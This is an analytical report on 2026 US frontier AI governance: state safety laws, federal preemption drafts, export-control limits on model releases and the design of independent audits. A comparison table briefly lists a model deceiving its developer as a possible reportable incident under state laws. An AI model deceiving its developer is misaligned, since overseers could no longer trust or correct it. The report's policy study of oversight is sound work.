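In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that such development crosses state lines and affects national security. It also recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

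The recommendations included federal protections for children and artists, but no duty for frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits. Another recommendation was that Congress not create a new AI regulator. If Congress had followed the recommendations, it would have overridden the California and New York laws without enacting a federal equivalent. Such a bill would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, but Democrats who cared about catastrophic risks would have had little reason to support it.

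### Colorado's AI Act

The December order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024 for criticism, the only state law it treated this way. The act dealt with discrimination rather than frontier safety. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate, and to assess the effects of those systems.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged legislators to change it and said he would prefer a national approach. The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025, and in August they postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

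In March 2026, a working group that Polis convened proposed a replacement. xAI sued to block the original act in April, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, legislators passed SB 189, which dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, and to let them correct errors and ask for human review.

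The original act therefore never took effect, which left the lawsuit with nothing to challenge before a court could decide whether the act was constitutional. The Justice Department got most of what it wanted, but no ruling that it could use against other states.

Colorado began to retreat from its AI act before the executive order or the xAI lawsuit, so its case does not prove that federal pressure works. The governor's doubts, the industry's lobbying and the first postponement all came before the order, and the working group made its proposal before xAI sued. The order and the lawsuit may still have hurried legislators or weakened the act's defenders.

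Bullock lists even Colorado's milder law, SB 189, among those that the next federal proposal would almost certainly have overridden.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

The political argument changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was unusually good at cyberattacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the announcement had persuaded her to work on a federal law with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium. On June 4, they and four other members of Congress from both parties released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

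The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, it offered national versions of the main state duties and higher authorized funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million a year. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have had to provide the money. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows.

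Readers can compare the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with the state laws it would have displaced by using *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, and *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

| | State frontier laws | June 2026 federal draft |
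|---|---|---|
| Developers with the lighter duties | Any company that trains a frontier model | Only those with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Theft of a model's weights | An incident only if it leads to death or injury | An incident even if nobody is hurt |
| Model deceives its developer | Can count as an incident | Not listed as an incident |
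| Outside audit | Illinois only: checks compliance | Checks compliance and whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per day |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect staff who report a catastrophic danger | Protects staff who report a violation of federal law |

The draft was stronger than the state laws on audits, theft and penalties, but weaker than New York's and Illinois's on reporting deadlines. A company that took ten days to report an incident would no longer have broken any law. The whistleblower clause would also have weakened protection if it replaced California's, because building a dangerous model can be legal and an employee who reported one might have had no protection.

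Trahan's office called this "cooperative federalism". State attorneys general could have received the companies' confidential reports and enforced the federal rules in court, so weak federal enforcement would not have ended oversight. The sponsors also argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject. In the Bloomberg Government op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they added that a national framework would help the United States shape international standards before other countries did.

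The arrangement resembles federal nutrition labeling, in which states can enforce a national rule but not strengthen it. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and "preempt" others, such as a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no such distinction. Either way, the states would have lost the power to set their own rules.

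Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national law should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaced. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, rejected the preemption outright.

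### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Bullock, who had argued for narrow preemption, in which federal law displaces only the state laws it replaces, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

His main reason for praise was that serious risks to national security may require complicated regulation within a few years, and only the federal government has the money and expertise for it. An agency cannot build that expertise in a few months after something goes wrong, so he saw value in starting early even if the first rules were modest.

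Bullock gives the Illinois audit as an example. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but doesn't explicitly give any Illinois agency the power to define them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI would have licensed auditors, set minimum requirements and revoked the licenses of auditors who lost their independence. This would have addressed much of Europe's problem with lenient certifiers, although developers would still have chosen which licensed auditor to hire.

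The draft would also have helped with safety plans by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for them. Bullock says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal plan in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

But Bullock found two gaps in the federal duties. One was the whistleblower clause, and the other was that the draft did not clearly require a company to improve safeguards an auditor found inadequate. CAISI could fine a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office told Bullock it might fix both gaps. The draft also protected auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, which removed one reason for them to be careful.

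He objected mainly to the preemption clause. He would have accepted it as a fair exchange if it had covered only the three frontier laws and others like them. He doubted that courts would read "specifically regulating" so narrowly, because they often consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court said the sales ban did so in effect.

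The same reasoning could defeat a state law on chatbots for children. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law would appear to regulate a product already in use, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock thought the draft might override several child-safety laws in this way, and would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

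He worried even more about how a ban would affect laws that states had not yet written. The three frontier laws were meant as a first step, and a ban through 2029 would have stopped states from responding as models became more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he thought the country might be left with rules written for the models of 2026.

The sunset partly answers this objection, since states would eventually have regained their powers. But Congress could have extended the ban, as it did the ban on internet taxes, and three years is a long time in AI. Bullock acknowledges that his case for the federal duties depends on the Commerce Department wanting to write strong rules. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Under the draft, a reluctant department could have set a low minimum that states could not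 exceed.

### The July bill and OpenAI's blueprint

In July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors turned its frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the subjects the federal rules would cover: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Laws protecting minors and rules on how companies use AI would have survived.

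The new clause barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those subjects. Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, while the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, described it as overriding new state laws. It is therefore unclear whether the clause would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 or only from adding to it.

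The bill would also have strengthened federal oversight by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could have lasted up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a full written finding. Violating a suspension order could have cost a company $10 million a day.

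The bill was weaker on coverage. It kept the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations and let a Commerce official raise it by regulation, which would release developers from the law. The official would have to lower the threshold to cover most of the 2026 Claude models, but the summary mentions no power to do that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI auditors, was more favorable. Capitol Releases quotes him arguing that a market of auditors answerable for real results would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

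OpenAI had proposed its own federal framework, under which CAISI would test frontier models before release but could not block a model that did badly. The framework also relied on private assessors and on holding developers liable for severe harm. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, warned that the testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. It added that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier companies to examine.

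According to the critique, liability is the hardest part because the blueprint reduced it to a single principle. This omission is serious because, if CAISI cannot stop a release, the threat of paying for the damage is the main thing that would make a company act on a bad test result. A national law based on the blueprint would give OpenAI the uniform rules it prefers, but it would give the government less power over a dangerous model than the FRONTIER Act would.

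### Federal control of releases without a new law

While Congress debated, Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 calling for a voluntary program in which the government could test top models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency would lead the evaluation of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order said it did not create a licensing system.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably exclude foreigners, so it had to withdraw the model from everyone. The department allowed the model to return on July 1. Later that summer, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many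 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

This power is stronger than any in the state laws, which cannot stop a release, but it is also much less predictable. Congress wrote the export laws for other purposes, and Bullock notes that Anthropic received no formal process before losing its product. Officials can also apply such powers to one company and not another, or stop using them after an election. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Those orders would have come with a hearing and a right to go to court.

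The federal controls do not displace the state laws, but they weaken the administration's case against those laws. The administration has been arguing that safety plans and incident reports burden developers too much, yet it took a leading model off the market for almost three weeks.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act moved slowly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026). On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents with AI agents. The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could add to (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

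Developers were still asking for less oversight. In October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim thought the bill could make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The proposals that followed were closer to the coalition's position than to Anthropic's. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

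| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent auditors | Independent auditors | Government staff working inside the companies |
| What a model must pass | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
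| Main addition | Keeps the audit system of the earlier bill | A license for each advanced model | Liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI require companies to keep meaningful human oversight, which could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

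The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, eight months after the Illinois audit. A federal ceiling that took effect at once would leave developers with few duties until the federal rules began. A federal floor would avoid this by leaving the state laws in force.

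The FRONTIER Act may also have lost its main Republican supporter by dropping preemption. Obernolte led the earlier version but is not formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy's sponsorship shows that a Republican can back a federal floor, but the bill would need many more votes to pass.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published by Lawfare, predicted that the result would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

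The clearest effect is on bills that would only take powers away from states. Republicans could no longer pass a moratorium in a budget bill without Democratic votes. The Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz shaped the 2025 moratorium, will also have a Democratic majority. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, opposed that moratorium and is in line to lead the committee. In October, she set out a plan for governing frontier AI, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

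Passing a strong federal law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors of the December proposals will have to reintroduce them. Preemption could return as a condition of Republican support. Some Democrats might accept it, since Trahan and two other House Democrats did in 2026.

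The most likely short-term federal result is therefore a stalemate, in which neither party can impose its version. A stalemate is much better for state laws than a ceiling, because the laws remain in force and states can still strengthen them while Congress argues.

### Did the threat of preemption change state laws?

Supporters of state AI laws often say the threat of a federal override has scared state legislators into doing less, and sometimes say it has pushed them to act before Congress does. Both effects are plausible, and there is some evidence for the first.

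The clearest case is in Utah, where the White House told state senators in February 2026 that it categorically opposed a bill by a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to make frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill did not become law. Bills fail for many reasons, but the White House objected to this one while legislators were still considering it. The sponsor in Ohio planned to consult the White House before introducing a bill, which also suggests caution. The deterrent effect seems strongest among Republicans, who risk a conflict with their own party's president.

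The threat of a federal override did little to stop AI legislation in Democratic states. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the moratorium failed. Hochul signed New York's law little more than a week after the December executive order. Illinois acted a month after the Great American AI Act appeared. The Massachusetts Senate passed its stricter rules in the same week that Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act.

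All four legislatures were already working on frontier bills, so these dates do not show that the threat made the states move faster. States did have a reason to hurry, because a federal law that blocked only new obligations, as the July bill appeared to, would benefit those that had already acted. But showing that this influenced anyone would require a legislator's account of changing the schedule for that reason, or a bill that suddenly moved faster.

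Federal opposition also does little to explain why the frontier laws became milder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the move from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed eight months before the House passed its moratorium. New York narrowed its law because of pressure from companies and California's example. The threat of preemption is clearer in the equivalence clauses, which let developers use a federal standard if one ever exists.

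State laws have had a more visible influence on Congress. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The federal draft also required outside audits, as the Illinois bill did. In 2025, Republican leaders wanted to remove state rules without replacing them. A year later, anyone who wanted to displace those rules had to offer at least the same duties in federal law, and bills that did so still did not pass.

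## One audit duty under five arrangements, and the safeguards each needs

An annual independent audit is a useful duty for comparing the arrangements, because Illinois has already enacted one and two of the three main bills in Congress rely on independent auditors. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue sells one frontier model in all fifty states. In its safety framework, the developer promises to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it skipped the test before its latest release. An auditor who compared the framework with the test records would discover the omission. The consequences depend on who chose the auditor, who reads the report and who can act on it.

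Legislators could design each arrangement in several ways. The table assumes the version that seems likeliest from the laws and bills so far.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who picks and accredits the auditor | Who sees the findings | Who can punish | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching state laws | Each legislature, using a shared text | Developer picks; nobody accredits | Every state and the public, with redactions | Each state's attorney general | Each legislature amends its own law |
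| Mutual recognition of audits | The state that approves the audit | Developer picks the state and the auditor; that state accredits | The approving state, and others if it shares them | The approving state; others only for duties they have kept | Each state changes its own rule, but the developer can use another's |
| Compact commission | The commission | Commission accredits and assigns | The commission and its member states | Member states' attorneys general | The commission votes, within limits set by legislatures |
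| Federal floor | A federal agency, and any state that wants more | Agency accredits; developer picks from its list | The agency and the states | The agency and the states | The agency or Congress raises the minimum; states can go further |
| Federal ceiling | A federal agency alone | Agency accredits; developer picks from its list | The agency, and states if Congress allows it | The agency, and states if Congress allows it | Only the agency or Congress can change it |

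### Matching laws and the choice of auditor

If every state copied the Illinois law, the developer could hire one auditor to examine its records once and write fifty nearly identical reports. Each state's attorney general could then sue over the skipped test. At $1 million for a first violation, fifty lawsuits could cost the developer up to $50 million, or 1 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.02 percent for a single state's lawsuit.

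But the states would all depend on an auditor the developer had picked and paid, so one lenient report would mislead all fifty. Illinois tries to prevent this by banning payments that depend on the audit's result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider such a ban necessary but too weak, because auditors may still think future work depends on favorable findings. They suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy, but they do not recommend any one of these because there is little evidence about which works best.

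Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

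The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about a company's internal controls. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when they do not depend on the company they are checking.

The safeguard for matching laws is therefore to have a state agency assign the auditor and pay it from fees. Illinois already charges large developers to cover the cost of running its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way. The main drawbacks are that the agency might choose badly, especially while few auditors know the field, and that the developer would have to show its secrets to a firm it did not choose.

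California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one, while Illinois requires an audit but does not license auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on September 9, 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone auditing AI for compliance with state law to join a state registry first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. But legislators dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while working on the audit.

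The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the responsible agency to create procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. A draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required a state commission to write standards for the audits themselves.

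An earlier version would also have required courts in injury suits to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have made a lenient certifier much more valuable to a developer. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Illinois could amend its law to require an auditor that California has designated, which would give Illinois accredited auditors without a new agency. The designations would probably come too late for the first audits, because California has until January 1, 2028 to write its criteria, and the Illinois audit duty starts that day.

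### What a state needs before it accepts another state's audit

Under mutual recognition, the developer could get one audit in the most lenient state and use it everywhere. If that state required auditors only to confirm that the company has a testing policy, the auditor would not open the test records, and Illinois would have to accept a report that missed the skipped test. The Illinois attorney general could still sue if a whistleblower revealed the skipped test, but Illinois could no longer rely on routine audits to find it.

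A common minimum would solve this problem, as it did for risky goods in Europe. States could base the minimum on the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they see more confidential information, take fewer statements on trust and examine the whole company as well as its models. States could agree to recognize only audits that reach this second level.

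Even that would not reliably expose a fraud as determined as PIP's. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A common minimum also takes time to negotiate, and a state below it would have to raise its standard or stay out.

SB 813 contains a small version of this safeguard. Under the bill, California's agency should accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable, but only if they also meet California's requirements.

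A state should also be able to refuse an audit for cause, for example because the lead auditor owns shares in the developer. But a state might invent reasons to refuse and force the company to pay for another audit. Requiring written reasons within a short deadline would limit this, although a regulator with few staff might then run out of time and accept a bad audit.

The right to refuse is of little use if a state cannot see what went wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a published report can leave out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.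 METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

The Illinois act gives the auditor no such right to comment. The developer makes the redactions and describes its reasons for them. It can also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copying documents.

States that recognize one another's audits would therefore need to share the full audit reports, along with any incident reports that cast doubt on those audits. Every extra copy increases the chance that someone steals a trade secret or learns how to defeat a safeguard. States could reduce that risk by letting officials read the reports only at a secure site, but this would make it harder for a small agency to study them closely.

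### An audit run by a compact commission

A compact commission could accredit auditors, assign one to the developer and receive the full report. Every member state would learn of the skipped test at the same time, and each attorney general could seek a penalty. The commission could also vote to improve the audit standard.

The most likely way for the commission to weaken oversight would be to vote for a standard below that of its strictest members. For example, it might require an audit only every two years, although Illinois requires one every year. The insurance compact adopted a standard below Colorado's rule on suicide exclusions in the same way.

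The members could prevent this by treating the commission's standard as a minimum that each state may exceed. But developers would then lose some of the uniformity that might persuade them to support the compact. A commission that accredits and assigns every auditor would also be an obvious target for lobbying, and one bad accreditation would affect every member.

### A federal audit as a floor or a ceiling

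Suppose the Commerce Department licenses auditors, as the June 2026 federal draft proposed, but tells them to check only that a company has a testing policy. Under a federal floor, Illinois could still require the auditor to read the test records, and the auditor would find the skipped test. Under a federal ceiling, no state could require this, so an auditor could miss the skipped test every year until the department changed its standard.

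A federal floor is most likely to weaken through neglect. The department could stop enforcing it, and states that had relied on federal officials might have no staff ready to take over. To guard against this, Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard and require the department to send them the audit findings. The developer might then face several lawsuits over one skipped test, and states would have to pay for expertise they seldom used.

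A ceiling is most likely to weaken as models change while the standard stays the same. An expiry date would eventually return power to the states. But companies would not know which rules would apply afterward, and some might delay spending on compliance in the hope of a weaker law. Congress could also extend the preemption without improving the audit.

A better design might end the preemption automatically unless the department had reviewed the audit standard within the past year. An administration that wanted to keep state laws preempted would then have a reason to maintain the standard. It could still conduct a token review, so the law would need to say what a review must cover.

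### What audits cost, and who could carry them out

There appears to be no published estimate of what an Illinois-style audit would cost a frontier developer. The nearest official figure is for California's auditor registry. The agency that would run it expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the registry covers auditors of many kinds of AI. If five large developers split the whole cost equally, each would pay $1 million to $2 million a year.

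Other published figures are too different to settle the question. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that outside verification of an ordinary high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, would cost €3,000 to €7,500, but such a system is far simpler to check than a frontier developer.

As a rough estimate, suppose an audit takes 20 specialists three months, and each specialist costs $500,000 a year. The audit would cost $2.5 million, or 0.05 percent of the example developer's revenue. If each of the fifty states required its own audit, the total would be $125 million, or 2.5 percent of revenue.

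Finding enough specialists would then be a bigger problem than money. Each audit in this example takes five years of specialist work, so fifty audits at each of five developers would need 1,250 full-time specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. They estimate that Apollo Research, one of the best-known evaluators, has about 15 to 20 employees, so a single audit could occupy all of them.

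This shortage is the best practical argument for one shared audit, but it also makes auditors' independence harder to protect. Other professions often worry when an auditor gets more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. A firm that audited only the five largest developers, for equal fees, would get 20 percent from each. Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

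They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. That board oversees the auditors of thousands of companies and budgeted about $400 million for 2025. An AI version would be far smaller, but it would compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts.

The developer would also face less visible legal risks. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on outside audits, warns that an audit report can show regulators where to look and become evidence in a lawsuit. It therefore suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Careful legal review is reasonable, but if lawyers discourage staff from writing down problems, the auditor will have less evidence to examine.

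### How far models move while a rule waits for revision

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. If the trend continued, growth over any period would be:

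growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days, the longest gap between evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's text | 1.1 | About 2 times |
| One year, the gap between Illinois audits | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 18 months, the wait before most SAFE AI Act duties begin | 5 | 32 times |
| Three years, a plausible time to revise a statute | 10 | About 1,000 times |

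The three-year figure is very sensitive to the pace. Doubling every four months would mean nine doublings, or growth of about 500 times. It is also doubtful that anyone could measure so much growth. The best public models in METR's study reached about 27 hours, which the three-year figure would turn into more than 27,000 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and nobody can time people on a 14-year task.

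A model that can complete longer tasks is not proportionally more dangerous either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

Legislatures can safely put some rules in statutes because fast progress won't make them obsolete. A ban on auditors owning shares in their clients will make as much sense in 2029 as in 2026, and so will an auditor's right to see test records and a whistleblower's right to report a danger. The computing threshold, the list of dangers to test for and the events that require a new audit go out of date quickly, so an agency should be able to change them without a new act.

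The threshold shows why writing even a better measure into law is risky. According to backslashN, Anthropic said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, so a slightly lower threshold might still miss them. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. But Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A statute could instead require an agency to cover models close to the most advanced ones and to publish a new test every year.

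That flexibility would make coverage harder to predict and let developers challenge each change in court. An agency under political pressure could also use the same power to exempt them. Legislators could let the agency tighten the test by regulation but require a new statute to loosen it, though some outdated duties would then remain in force for years.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. They propose examining slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident separately, and monitoring the fastest changes automatically. In the biological weapons example, an annual audit might not reveal the skipped test until eleven months after the release, while a review triggered by the release could have caught it at once. Frequent reviews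 would need more auditors, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger one.

### One federal tester or several enforcers

A federal laboratory has clear advantages for the most dangerous tests. Lehane argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access to classified systems. The argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, where an evaluator needs secret knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help. Even Newsom called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's auditor laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

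OpenAI also has an interest in dealing with one tester, especially since its blueprint would not let that tester block a release. If a single federal agency were the only enforcer, a president could weaken oversight of every developer by replacing a few officials. Europe had a similar problem with privacy enforcement when so many cases depended on Ireland's regulator.

Having several enforcers makes it more likely that at least one will act on a violation. If three agencies each have a 50 percent chance of ignoring one because of political pressure or lack of money, and each decides independently, the chance that all three ignore it is 12.5 percent. But companies may face repeated investigations and conflicting settlements.

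But three enforcers who read the same bad audit report are no more likely than one to learn about the skipped test. More enforcers help when officials lack the will to act, but catching a violation that the audit missed takes a second set of evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. That could catch more mistakes than a single yearly audit. But a voluntary program lets the company choose the evaluators and end their access, so a law would have to protect both the selection of evaluators and their access.

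The federal government could therefore run the classified tests, while independent auditors checked the company's conduct and both federal and state officials could punish violations. Passing on the results would be the difficult part, because most state officials could not read a classified report. The laboratory would have to give them an unclassified conclusion, such as whether the model passed. A state that doubted the conclusion would need staff with security clearances, and the federal government decides who gets those.
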